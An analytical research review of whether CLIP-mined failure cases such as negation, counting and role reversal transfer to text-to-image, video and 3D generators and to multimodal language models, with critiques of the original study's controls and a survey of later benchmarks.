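We would expect this link between similarity and failure if the encoder's confusion carried through to the images. But the plot seems to combine mined and control pairs. Mined pairs have higher similarity almost by design, and they also fail more often, so the plot could slope upwards even if similarity made no difference within either group. Comparing mined and control pairs with the same similarity would help settle this. It is also uncertain exactly where the jump occurs, because with 200 pairs there are only a few in each similarity range.

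A third of pairs around the threshold still produced acceptable images, and Tong and colleagues warn that the threshold depends on the generator.

#### What counts as a failed pair

If a generator draws much the same scene for two different captions, an annotator who guesses which caption produced each image will get at least one of the two wrong 75% of the time. The observed 80% is close to that, so the images may have carried very little information about which caption produced them.

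An image can fail this test even when it suits its caption. One of the mined pairs is "a table with several books" and "a table with a few books". A picture of four books suits both captions, so an annotator forced to choose between them will often choose wrongly. When Tong and colleagues asked about this problem, the annotators considered about 9% of the mined prompts visually identical. Even if all of those pairs were among the failures, removing them would lower the failure rate only to 71 of 91, or 78%. Captions that overlap without being identical, like the two about books, could have a larger effect.

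The failure rate per pair can also be higher than the rate per image. Between 40% and 80% of the images were wrong, depending on how often both images in a failed pair were wrong. Someone who types a single mined caption faces a risk in that range.

A more serious weakness is that the control pairs were easier to tell apart. For the paper's example pair, "a woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "a beautiful landscape painting on a wall", the generator only has to show a woman at work or a picture on a wall. Many mined pairs differ by a single word or by word order, so the generator has to get that detail right. Some of the lift of 3.9 must come from this difference in difficulty, which would exist with any encoder.

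MultiMon has already produced better controls. GPT-4 wrote 82 pairs about attributes, such as a tall or a short pine tree, and nearly two thirds of them fell below the 0.88 threshold. The pairs below it that differ by only one word would make good controls, since CLIP separates them better than it separates "few" from "many". If generators handled these pairs well and failed on the quantifier pairs, the encoder would be a much more likely cause. If they failed equally on both, that would suggest they have trouble with fine distinctions in general. The test could start soon, because the public code that Tong, Jones and Steinhardt released with the MultiMon paper, *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Models with Language Models*, includes the annotation script and an answer file.

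### Did the same pairs fail on all four generators?

Tong and colleagues tested each mined pair on only one generator, so their study doesn't show whether the same pair would fail on others. They gave each of the four generators about 25 pairs but report only the combined failure rate, so the results also don't show whether the generators performed alike. An overall rate of 80% could mean that every generator failed on 80% of its pairs, or that the three Stable Diffusion models failed on 93% and Midjourney on 40%.

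Even if all four generators had a failure rate of 80%, the share of pairs that fail on every one of them could be anything from 20% to 80%. If their failures were independent, it would be 41%. An evaluator who wants a list of prompts that break every product needs to know the actual share, and could measure it by running the same 100 pairs on all four.

Tong and colleagues nevertheless write that "the same inputs produce failures across all tested text-to-image systems". They support this with a figure in which two prompts, "a shelf with few books" and "a cat lying outside a box", each go wrong on SDXL, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E. To find such examples, they ran both captions of a pair and selected one incorrect output. The figure shows that some prompts can fail on all four systems, but not how common such prompts are. DALL-E appears only in examples of this kind and wasn't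 part of the 80% result.

The study doesn't report results by category either. If the 100 mined pairs were spread evenly, each category had about seven, too few to tell whether negation transfers better than intensity, or whether the homonym pairs, which CLIP mostly distinguishes, failed less often. So the 80% figure is evidence that MultiMon's categories transfer as a group, but not that any particular category does.

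### Which of these systems used CLIP?

Tong and colleagues attribute the shared failures to a shared encoder and write that all the systems they tested "(likely)" rely on CLIP to encode text. The developers' papers confirm this for some systems only:

| System | Text encoder | Evidence from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | original CLIP | part of the 80% result |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP | part of the 80% result |
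| SDXL | original CLIP and OpenCLIP | part of the 80% result |
| Midjourney 5.1 | presumed to be CLIP | part of the 80% result |
| DALL-E, through New Bing | CLIP, if it matched DALL-E 2 | selected examples |
| VideoFusion | CLIP, if it was ModelScope's release | selected examples |
| Shap-E | CLIP | selected examples |

The Stable Diffusion entries follow Podell and colleagues' account of the product line. The evidence for DALL-E is second-hand. *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes DALL-E 2 as using CLIP's text encoder, but Tong and colleagues accessed DALL-E through Microsoft's New Bing, and a hosted product may differ from the published model.

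We can't infer from Midjourney's failures which text encoder it uses, because many of the same prompts also failed on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, which encode text differently from CLIP.

Tong and colleagues don't specify which version of CLIP they mined, either in the paper or in the instructions for their code. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have different text encoders, so the mined one can't be in both. At least roughly a quarter of the test therefore measured transfer between two encoders of similar design, not from an encoder to a system that contains it. If the pairs failed equally often on both generators, that would suggest the weakness comes from CLIP-style training in general, but we can't check this from the combined figure.

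### The wind turbine

Given the prompt "a wind turbine at rest", the video generator VideoFusion produced a turbine with its blades turning. The prompt "a car stops for red light" resulted in a video of a car that drove on. Tong and colleagues point out that a turbine at rest and a turbine in motion could look identical in a still picture. Mining the text encoder can therefore turn up errors that an image generator could not show.

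Whether CLIP's text encoder is responsible for the turning blades depends partly on which model generated the video. In the published version of VideoFusion (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a component called the prior turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, and the networks that draw the frames work from that embedding instead of receiving the caption's vectors directly. During training, those networks received the image embedding of the clip's middle frame. A single frame of a wind turbine reveals little about whether the blades are moving, so this design could lose the words "at rest" even with a perfect text encoder. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the prior may struggle to fit a long caption's information about time into the embedding.

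But Tong and colleagues accessed the model through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and probably ran a different system. Alibaba's ModelScope platform released a video model there as *text-to-video-ms-1.7b*. Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on VideoFusion, describe a ModelScope model of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters. Their model takes its text vectors directly from a CLIP encoder, ViT-H/14, so a confusion in that encoder could directly affect the video frames.

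The developers also used weights from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to initialise the part of this model that generates individual frames. A prompt that fails on both systems is weaker evidence than two independent failures, because the systems share trained weights as well as an encoder.

Another possible explanation is the training videos. Both candidate models were trained on WebVid, a set of about 10 million captioned clips, and the published turbine frames carry the watermark of the stock agency Shutterstock. People who film wind turbines for stock footage presumably prefer them turning, so a model trained on such clips might set the blades in motion whenever the prompt mentions a turbine. A simple first check would be to generate several videos each for "a wind turbine", "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion". If the blades turn equally often for all three, the next step would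 be to try objects that stock footage often shows standing still, such as parked cars.

Later video generators rely less on CLIP. In *HunyuanVideo* (2024), a multimodal language model encodes the prompt, and CLIP supplies one extra vector as an overall summary. Meta's Movie Gen combines a CLIP variant with two text-only encoders, according to *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025), and Open-Sora-Plan uses a multilingual T5. The turbine prompt might still fail on any of these systems, but a result from 2023 gives little reason to expect it.

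### The dining chairs

For 3D, Tong and colleagues used Shap-E, an OpenAI model that turns a caption into a 3D object. Given "a table and 4 chairs", it produced eight chairs. It also failed on "a cake with 3 candles", "an open door" and "a full cup", and produced a stop sign instead of a yield sign.

CLIP's confusions should matter most in Shap-E. Its text version receives the caption as a single token containing its CLIP text embedding (Jun and Nichol, 2023). Unlike Stable Diffusion 1.5, Shap-E gets no vectors for individual words, so two captions with nearly the same embedding give it nearly the same information.

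Jun and Nichol had already reported the problem with chairs and explained it differently. They found that Shap-E doesn't reliably produce the right number of objects when a prompt asks for more than two, and has trouble assigning different attributes to different objects. They think the likely cause is too little training data that pairs 3D objects with captions. Their data included several million 3D objects, but they collected only 120,000 of the captions from human annotators. Either explanation would account for the eight chairs, so the example isn't evidence for one over the other.

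A comparison in the same paper suggests that the text embedding leaves much of a generator's behaviour undetermined. Jun and Nichol trained Shap-E and an earlier design, Point-E, on the same data, with the same base architecture and the same way of feeding in CLIP's text embedding. The main difference was that Point-E produces a cloud of points, while Shap-E produces a function that describes the object's surface and colour. For some captions, the two models consistently behaved differently. But when they received images instead of captions, they tended to share failures, such as adding a handle to a mug whose handle wasn't visible. Jun and Nichol take this as a sign that training data, architecture and the input image matter more than the form of the output. The shared failures are real transfer between 3D generators, but the two models have so much in common that this is little evidence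 about CLIP in particular.

Measuring a failure rate for Shap-E would take little effort, most of it spent counting the items in each output. Shap-E takes about 13 seconds to generate an object on a single GPU of the kind its developers used, so five attempts at each caption in MultiMon's 82 numerical pairs, or 820 objects, would take about three hours.

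## Do these failures recur in generators that do not use CLIP, including those of 2025 and 2026?

Some of these failures recur in generators that have replaced CLIP with a language model. They still often fail on negation, although colours, small numbers and simple positions have become much easier. The direct evidence is a small 2023 test in which Tong and colleagues ran prompts mined on CLIP through two generators with other encoders. The evidence about generators from 2025 and 2026 comes from benchmarks that test similar categories with new prompts, so it can show that failures in a category persist, but not whether the mined prompts still fail.

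### The 27 prompts

Tong and colleagues report failures on 70.8% of inputs for DeepFloyd, which encodes prompts with T5, and 69.3% for DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary encoder. They gave both generators the 27 prompts from the figures in their paper's first version and judged the images by hand. The prompts included "an empty glass", "a woman proposing to a man" and "a birthday cake with 7 candles".

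The prompts in those figures can't have been chosen for failing on DALL-E 3, which wasn't yet available. But they were chosen because they produced visibly wrong images on other generators, which favours prompts that are hard for any model. Photographs of soccer mostly show players kicking the ball, so "the soccer player throws the ball" would probably be hard for a generator with any encoder.

The test also had no control set, so we don't know how often the two generators failed on ordinary prompts. DeepFloyd's lift would be 3.5 if it failed on 20% of them, but only 1.4 if it failed on half. We can't substitute the 20.5% control rate from the main MultiMon test, because it comes from four other generators and counts a pair as failed if either of its two images is wrong.

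Some of the prompts are hard to judge. It isn't obvious how tall "a slightly tall building" should be or what a correct picture of "a plane flying below the sky" looks like, and a still image can hardly distinguish "a man closing a book" from a man opening one. If 19 of the 27 prompts failed, and six of those failures were this debatable, 13 of the other 21 prompts (62%) still failed.

The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of failures among 27 prompts, since 18 failures would be 66.7% and 19 would be 70.4%. The DeepFloyd figure could be 17 out of 24, but no total below 75 gives 69.3%. Unless 69.3% is a misprint, Tong and colleagues must have counted several images or several judgements for at least some prompts, and they don't explain how. With 27 prompts, a rate of about 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 84%, and extra images of the same prompts would do little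 to narrow it.

The two rates are nearly equal, but the share of prompts that failed on both generators could be anywhere from 40% to 69%. Only about five prompts concern negation or absence and only three give an exact number, which is too few to compare categories.

Despite these problems, a failure rate anywhere near 70% means many of the prompts can fail in generators that don't use CLIP's text encoder. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training data of different encoders may have the same blind spots.

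### Mining T5 itself

Tong and colleagues also repeated the MultiMon procedure with T5 in place of CLIP. GPT-4 proposed eight categories, and new pairs written to fit them had an average success rate of 77.3%, compared with 71% for CLIP's 14 categories. This difference doesn't show that T5 is the worse encoder, because Tong and colleagues calibrated the 0.88 threshold for CLIP and describe no such calibration for T5, whose similarities may run higher or lower for reasons unrelated to meaning.

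Three of the eight categories have clear counterparts on CLIP's list: negation, homonyms, and who does what to whom. A fourth, "implicit vs explicit contexts", resembles CLIP's category of absence or presence, since its example contrasts a sky with no bird and a sky filled with birds. The description of a fifth category, comparatives and superlatives, is about the distance between a car and a truck. It is identical to a description from the CLIP run on self-driving, so it is probably a copying error.

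According to the paper, two T5 categories, ambiguous pronouns and temporal differences, don't occur in CLIP. CLIP's list also includes "temporal differences", but the two lists use the name for different things. For CLIP, the category covers events in the past, present or future, as in "a flower blooming in spring" and "a flower that will bloom in spring". For T5, it covers the time of day, such as sunrise and midnight. Someone who compared the lists by name would wrongly count this category as a transfer.

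Quantifiers, exact numbers and attributes are missing from T5's list, but this is weak evidence that T5 handles them well. The list contains only what GPT-4 identified in a small sample of extreme cases. The search also misses pairs that both T5 and DistilRoBERTa confuse, and there may be many, since both were trained only on text.

Prompts mined on T5 that failed on DeepFloyd include "an aquarium without fish" and "they are changing tires". Tong and colleagues also show prompts that failed on DeepFloyd but came out correctly on SDXL, which uses only versions of CLIP as text encoders. This suggests that some failures are specific to one encoder. But the pictures are selected examples, and the paper gives no failure rate for them.

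### An early comparison by category

Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, compared SDXL with generators that added T5. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 failure types, with the aim of causing failures, and people judged every image. These generators are now old, but the results show how differently the categories responded to the change. The table gives the share of correct images:

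| Category | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving each object its colour | 40% | 97% | 93% |
| Spatial relations | 10% | 23% | 50% |
| Tense and aspect | 23% | 42% | 58% |
| Opposite of a normal relation | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Negation | 46% | 46% | 25% |
| Counting | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer generators did better on colour, position and tense, but no better on negation. Flux was the best of the five generators but scored below SDXL on negation, although with so few prompts the gap could be due to chance. The zero scores for counting are partly due to the choice of prompts, since Hayes and colleagues found that SDXL's accuracy dropped sharply beyond very small numbers. We can't credit T5 with the improvements, because the newer systems also had different image networks and training data.

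### Negation in open generators

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested negation on later generators, most of which no longer use CLIP's text encoder. It used 4,800 prompts to compare positive statements, such as "a red cup" or "the backpack is above the parking meter", with negated ones, such as "a non-red cup" or "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Every named object must appear in the image, so a generator can't satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup. Software detects the objects, classifies their colour or material and measures their positions.

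The benchmark covers eleven configurations, with four images per prompt and 211,200 images in total. Elfatairy and colleagues don't list the text encoders, so the second column of this table gives the types that the developers have described. The scores are the percentages of correct images for prompts with a single statement:

| Generator | Text encoder | Positive | Negated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
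| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 36.1 | 44.1 | 80.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP | CLIP retrained on negation | 35.7 | 44.3 | 80.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 57.9 | 47.5 | 105.4 |
| HiDream-I1 | CLIP, T5 and a language model | 54.8 | 43.9 | 98.7 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | language model | 63.7 | 31.4 | 95.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | language model | 72.8 | 29.0 | 101.8 |
| Qwen-Image | vision-language model | 67.5 | 35.2 | 102.7 |
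| HunyuanImage-2.1 | vision-language model and a T5 variant | 66.2 | 44.7 | 110.9 |
| FLUX.2-dev | vision-language model | 76.3 | 42.6 | 118.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | its own language model | 55.2 | 54.8 | 110.0 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | its own language model | 67.2 | 48.7 | 115.9 |

Nine of the eleven generators scored lower on one negated statement than on one positive statement, by an average of 22.7 points. The two exceptions, both versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, are the only ones that rely on CLIP alone. Five newer generators scored below Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the negated prompts.

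A negated prompt is easier to satisfy by accident, because a cup can be non-red in many ways. A generator that often fails to make a cup red when asked will do well on "a non-red cup" without responding to the "non-". The scores therefore don't show that negation got harder when developers moved away from CLIP. Elfatairy and colleagues make this point and suggest a control prompt that doesn't mention the attribute, but leave it for future work.

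The sums in the last column are a rough substitute for that control. A generator that ignored negation entirely would draw the same kinds of pictures for "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". NegT2IBench's rule for a negated statement is the exact opposite of its rule for the positive one, so each picture could satisfy at most one of the two prompts. The two scores would then add up to at most 100, and to less if objects were missing or duplicated. A generator that handled both kinds of statement perfectly would reach 200.

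Seven of the nine newer generators have sums above 100, including FLUX.2-dev at 118.9. Most of them therefore seem to respond somewhat to negation, though their sums are still far below 200. The two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 reach only about 80, which gives no evidence that they respond to negation, though missing objects may be hiding a small response. The check assumes that the positive and negated prompts name similar objects and properties, which the benchmark's design roughly ensures. The scores also vary by about two points by chance, so a sum just above 100 is only weak evidence of a response.

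The same check helps interpret the results by category. Across all eleven configurations, accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% for one positive statement to 31.3% for one negated statement. If the generators had ignored the negation, accuracy would have fallen to 15% or lower, so "non-red" did keep some cups from being red. Accuracy on proximity hardly changed, from 45.8% to 43.2%, but this doesn't show that the generators followed the negation. The two figures add up to 89%, as we would expect if "not" had no effect and 11% of the images had missing or extra objects.

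For depth, the negated statements scored slightly higher, 44.0% against 41.7%. Elfatairy and colleagues attribute most of this to images in which neither object was clearly in front, which the benchmark counts as satisfying "not in front of". Such images made up over half of the successes on negated depth statements.

Generators often draw what the prompt rules out. Of the 280,067 statements that failed across the whole benchmark, 41.5% were negated statements for which the image showed what the prompt had excluded. Among failed statements about colour, the share was 61%. Errors by the grading software are unlikely to account for most of this. On 600 images that people also judged, the software's agreement with the majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72, compared with 0.66 between one person and the other two. The 0.72 may be slightly too high, because 140 of those images were also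 used to set the software's thresholds.

### Missing objects and closed generators

Most of MultiMon's examples of negation are about whole objects, such as "a sky without clouds". NegT2IBench doesn't test this kind of negation. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tests it, along with negated attributes and relations. It compares the images generated from a positive prompt and its negated counterpart, and measures how much less visible the negated thing becomes. A score of 1 would mean that the thing always appears when requested and never when negated.

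The open generators FLUX.2-klein-9B, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo scored between 0.02 and 0.04. Each score uses the median of three automatic judges: CLIP, a detector, and a model that answers questions about images. On average, the ratings from CLIP and the detector hardly changed between the positive and negated images, which can keep the score low even when a generator left out the negated thing. We therefore shouldn't read these scores as the share of prompts the generators handled correctly.

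The more informative evidence comes from people, who examined the images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image produced for 300 pairs of prompts. The negated thing was still visible in 87.3% of the images that should have lacked it. Only 6.2% of the pairs were clear successes, with the thing present in the first image and absent from the second. The annotators often disagreed, and language models wrote all the prompts, including odd ones such as "Abusir Pyramids hidden from view". Failure rates may be lower on ordinary requests, but the problem also occurs with simple sentences. All three generators drew an ambulance when the prompt said there was not one on the road.

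The generators could still differ on individual prompts. Given "The tiger is absent from the dense jungle clearing", FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image left out the tiger, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew it. The category recurs in all three, but a failure mined with this prompt on Stable Diffusion 3.5 would not transfer to the other two.

Gautam and colleagues also tested three closed generators. On the same 1,200 prompt pairs, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while the open generators averaged 0.027. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image had a similar advantage on 717 pairs. Midjourney v7 was indistinguishable from the open generators on 228 pairs, all with explicit negation, such as "no streetlights". Midjourney 5.1 was part of MultiMon's 80% result, so the product line still has the weakness two major versions later.

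The advantage of GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini is probably real, because it holds on identical prompts. Its size is less certain, because people didn't check the closed generators' images and the scores from two of the three automatic judges change so little. All three generators date from 2025, and neither negation benchmark covers the stronger ones that OpenAI and Google have released since.

### Small numbers and large numbers

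GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether generators can produce simple scenes with the correct objects, colours, positions and small counts. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) report in *GenOlympiad* that the score has risen from 0.61 at the benchmark's release to about 0.90 for recent generators. They consider the benchmark saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

Even the remaining 10% may mostly be grading errors. GenEval grades images with detection software that agrees less well with people as generators change, a problem called benchmark drift. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow prompts more closely, reports a check of 227 images that this software had marked wrong, in which GPT-5.5 judged 190 (84%) to be correct. If the same share applied to a generator with a score of 0.90, only about 1.6% of its images would really be wrong.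 This estimate is loose because the check used one method's images and didn't cover those that the software had marked right. Kamath and colleagues released GenEval 2 in 2025 to address the drift, and *EPIC* uses it for its main results.

So simple requests about number and position have become much easier. Harder ones have not. GenOlympiad consists of 801 prompts that Hu and colleagues wrote to be as difficult as possible for current generators, such as requests for 35 objects or for a drawing in three-point perspective. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which an image meets every requirement:

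| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, by writing code | 40.8 | 26.7 |

These scores are low by design. They show that generators still fail on quantity when the prompts are harder, but they don't suggest that Nano Banana Pro, Google's best-scoring generator on this benchmark, would fail on "a birthday cake with 7 candles". An evaluator who reran MultiMon's numerical pairs, most of which involve fewer than ten things, might find few failures in the best current generators and wrongly conclude that they no longer fail on quantity.

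The last row is for a different kind of system, a language model called GPT-6 Astra. Hu and colleagues asked it to write a web page, which a browser then displayed as a picture. Code can repeat an object exactly 35 times, so the higher score for quantity is unsurprising.

When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score for quantity rose from 13.2 to 24.3, but the score for spatial reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Whether a mined prompt fails may therefore depend on whether the product rewrites it before generating an image.

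Generators score lower on simple positions in NegT2IBench than in GenEval. Even without negation, the eleven configurations satisfied single statements about depth 41.7% of the time and about proximity 45.8% of the time. These averages include the two weak versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the benchmark often pairs unlikely objects, such as a horse and a computer mouse. Some positive statements about depth also fail because the scoring software can't determine which object is in front. Still, the gap between these figures and a GenEval score of 0.90 is a reason not to treat "position" as a single skill that a generator either has or lacks.

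### Which categories outlived CLIP?

Negation failures recur in generators without CLIP more clearly than any other category. They appear in open generators that use T5, language models or vision-language models, and in closed generators from 2025. From MultiMon's 2023 list, one could have correctly predicted that Qwen-Image would have trouble with negation, even though it doesn't contain CLIP's text encoder. But most of the newer systems seem to respond to negation part of the time.

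Colour failures, by contrast, have become less common. The generators tested in NegT2IBench produced the requested colour 85% of the time for a single object, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux rarely failed on Hayes and colleagues' prompts about colour. Generators still have difficulty when a prompt rules out a colour, which is a failure of negation.

MultiMon's descriptions of failures with number and position still point to real weaknesses, but an evaluator would need to write harder prompts to find them in the best generators. The evidence on quantifiers ends earlier, with Stable Diffusion 3, which still failed on most of Kajić and colleagues' prompts.

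Flux's 58% on Hayes and colleagues' tense prompts suggests gradual improvement, but the later benchmarks don't test tense. Whether generators have improved on role reversal, as in "a gazelle hunting a lion", is even less certain. FineGRAIN's nearest category is the opposite of a normal relation, and no generator exceeded 7% on it. GenOlympiad has a category for instructions that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it lost. The strict score in that category rose from 7.0 for GPT-Image-1 to 23.0 for GPT-Image-2.5, and Nano Banana Pro reached 27.8. Those prompts require an unusual scene but don't necessarily swap two roles, so they are only indirect evidence. A better test would give a current generator both "a lion hunting a gazelle" and "a gazelle hunting a lion", and count how often the lion is the hunter in each.

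All these benchmarks use still images, so they can't show whether a newer video generator would stop the wind turbine or whether a newer 3D generator would produce four dining chairs instead of eight.

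## Do failures mined from CLIP's image encoder recur in multimodal language models?

Multimodal language models often answer wrongly when asked about images that CLIP's image encoder confuses. In 2023, even GPT-4V failed on most pairs of such images, and later models do better but still score below people. It is less clear how much these failures have to do with CLIP, because the tests don't include comparable images that were not selected for confusing the encoder, the kind of control that MultiMon had.

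### From 150 pairs to 300 questions

The main test comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, which mined its CLIP-blind pairs from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images. The two images in each pair have vectors at most 18 degrees apart in CLIP but at least 53 degrees apart in DINOv2. The resulting MMVP benchmark has 150 pairs and 300 simple two-choice questions about details that CLIP had missed, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People chose the pairs and the details, so MMVP isn't a random sample of CLIP's confusions.

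A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so independent guesses would give a pair accuracy of 25%. GPT-4V scored 38.7%. Gemini also beat 25%, but LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Google's Bard did not. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so their pair accuracy was between 91% and 96%, depending on how often they missed both questions in a pair.

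LLaVA-1.5 got 37 pairs right (24.7%), about what guessing would produce. The original LLaVA got only about 6%. A model that gives the same answer for both images gets one of the two questions right but fails the pair, so a score far below 25% suggests that the model seldom changed its answer between the two images. We would expect this if CLIP had passed on nearly the same information about both images, but also if the language model tended to give one answer regardless of the image.

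The researchers tested GPT-4V for one such preference. It scored 40.3% when they swapped the order of the options and 37.3% when they relabelled the options from letters to numbers. They conclude that the problem is visual. The swap makes it unlikely that GPT-4V simply favours the first option, but the model could still favour "open" over "closed" for every butterfly, in either order.

### A correlation over nine patterns

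To find out whether the models share CLIP's particular weaknesses, *Eyes Wide Shut?* compared accuracy across its nine visual patterns. CLIP can't answer questions, so the researchers rewrote them as short descriptions and checked whether CLIP matched both images in a pair to the right ones. Each pattern had 15 pairs. These are the numbers that two of OpenAI's CLIP encoders got right:

| Pattern | CLIP at 224 pixels | CLIP at 336 pixels |
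|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 0 |
| Presence of specific features | 2 | 3 |
| State and condition | 3 | 6 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 3 |
| Position and relations | 2 | 1 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 3 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 3 | 5 |
| Text | 1 | 1 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 5 |

CLIP's accuracy on the nine patterns correlated with that of LLaVA-1.5 (0.87), Bard (0.79), Gemini (0.72), InstructBLIP (0.71) and GPT-4V (0.31). The researchers took the correlations for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP as a sign that these models inherit CLIP's weaknesses.

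With nine points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so every model's correlation except GPT-4V's is significant. But the estimates are very imprecise: the 95% confidence interval is about 0.09 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP and −0.45 to 0.81 for GPT-4V. The data can't show that these two models differ in how closely they follow CLIP.

A more serious problem is that the scores of the table's two encoders correlate at only 0.21, even though the encoders have the same design and almost the same size, and differ mainly in input resolution. A model whose scores correlate with one encoder's at 0.87 can't correlate with the other's at more than 0.66, just below the significance threshold. LLaVA-1.5 uses 336-pixel images, and *Eyes Wide Shut?* doesn't specify which encoder supplied the CLIP scores. If it was the 224-pixel one, the correlation depends almost entirely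 on colour. That encoder got between one and three pairs right on each of the other eight patterns, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

InstructBLIP may not contain OpenAI's encoder. *NaturalBench* (2024), a later benchmark, lists InstructBLIP's image encoder as EVA-G, apparently a CLIP-type encoder that another group trained. If so, InstructBLIP's 0.71 is evidence of transfer between similar encoders.

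Google and OpenAI hadn't disclosed the encoders in Bard, Gemini and GPT-4V. Bard's correlation with CLIP was higher than InstructBLIP's, but this doesn't show that Bard contained CLIP, because two models' scores can correlate simply because both find the same questions hard. GPT-4V's low correlation also doesn't show that OpenAI used a different encoder. However, the closed models' failures show that an evaluator with access only to CLIP could have written questions that Bard, and often GPT-4V, got wrong.

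### No pairs that CLIP separates

*Eyes Wide Shut?* didn't test any pairs that CLIP tells apart, so MMVP has no base rate from which to calculate a lift. The high human score shows that the questions are easy for people, but multimodal language models might do badly on any question about a small difference between two similar pictures.

The nearest substitute in the paper is LLaVA-1.5's score of 80.0% on VQAv2, a large set of ordinary questions about photographs. If its errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would get both questions in a pair right 64% of the time, far above 24.7%. But few VQAv2 questions are about the one detail that differs between two similar images, so this comparison probably exaggerates CLIP's role.

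As with MultiMon's captions, a fair control would use image pairs that look just as similar to people but that CLIP separates well. For a mined pair of dogs facing opposite ways, the control could be another pair of dogs facing opposite ways, with a lower CLIP similarity and the same question.

### The same images with other questions

Two other groups mined images in a similar way, and their results suggest that the choice of question matters a lot. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) built the tool VHTest, described in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They searched the MS-COCO photographs for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 under CLIP and at most 0.55 under DINOv2, and kept the 200 pairs most similar under CLIP. They wrote 800 starting questions, 100 for each of eight visual properties.

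GPT-4V answered 74.5% of these correctly. Its pair accuracy on MMVP was 38.7%, so it answered at most 69.3% of the individual questions correctly, even though guessing between two options would have helped it. One likely reason for the difference is that MMVP always asks about a detail on which the two images differ. Huang and colleagues needed 100 questions about every property, so some of their questions may ask about a property on which the images don't differ. For example, two photographs that CLIP confuses because of a dog's orientation may not differ in shape or size.

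The first column of this table gives GPT-4V's accuracy on the starting questions. The second gives its accuracy on a later set with newly generated images:

| Property | Mined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 48.7% |
| Size | 98% | 41.3% |
| Colour | 92% | 46.0% |
| Existence | 88% | 42.7% |
| Position | 70% | 54.7% |
| Counting | 60% | 21.3% |
| Reading text | 60% | 36.7% |
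| Orientation | 28% | 15.3% |

Orientation stands out as a weakness in both columns, and CLIP also did badly on it. GPT-4V had little trouble with the mined photographs for shape, size and colour. Huang and colleagues give the starting results only for GPT-4V, so we can't compare them with results for LLaVA-1.5, which is known to contain CLIP's encoder.

For the second set, the researchers had GPT-4V describe what kind of picture would cause each type of mistake. DALL-E 3 drew pictures from the descriptions, and people wrote 1,200 new questions and answers. GPT-4V scored 38.3% overall, LLaVA-1.5 22.9% and MiniGPT-v2 7.5%. Much of the set has only a loose connection to CLIP, so these scores are limited evidence about whether mined categories transfer to new inputs. The descriptions were supposed to summarise ten real failures per property, but GPT-4V had made no mistakes about shape and only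 two about size, so the researchers invented the rest. The new shape questions were hard for GPT-4V, but they did not come from any failure mined from CLIP.

The second study, *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), took images from ImageNet and MMVP with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99, and used people instead of DINOv2 to confirm that they looked different. The resulting benchmark, LazyBench, consists of 101 images for which the web version of GPT-4V had answered a yes/no question wrongly, so it can't show how often CLIP's confusions carry over to GPT-4V. When the researchers ran GPT-4V again through its developer interface, it answered 28.7% of the yes/no questions correctly, so those failures didn't recur in what was nominally the same model.

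LazyBench is more useful for locating the fault, because it has four questions about the same detail of each image. One image shows a motorcycle racer in a sleeveless suit. The yes/no question is whether the suit has long sleeves, and the hardest task is to describe what the racer is wearing on the upper body. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Description |
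|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.5% | 62.4% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna, 13B) | 35.6% | 57.4% | 70.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 34.7% | 52.5% | 48.5% |

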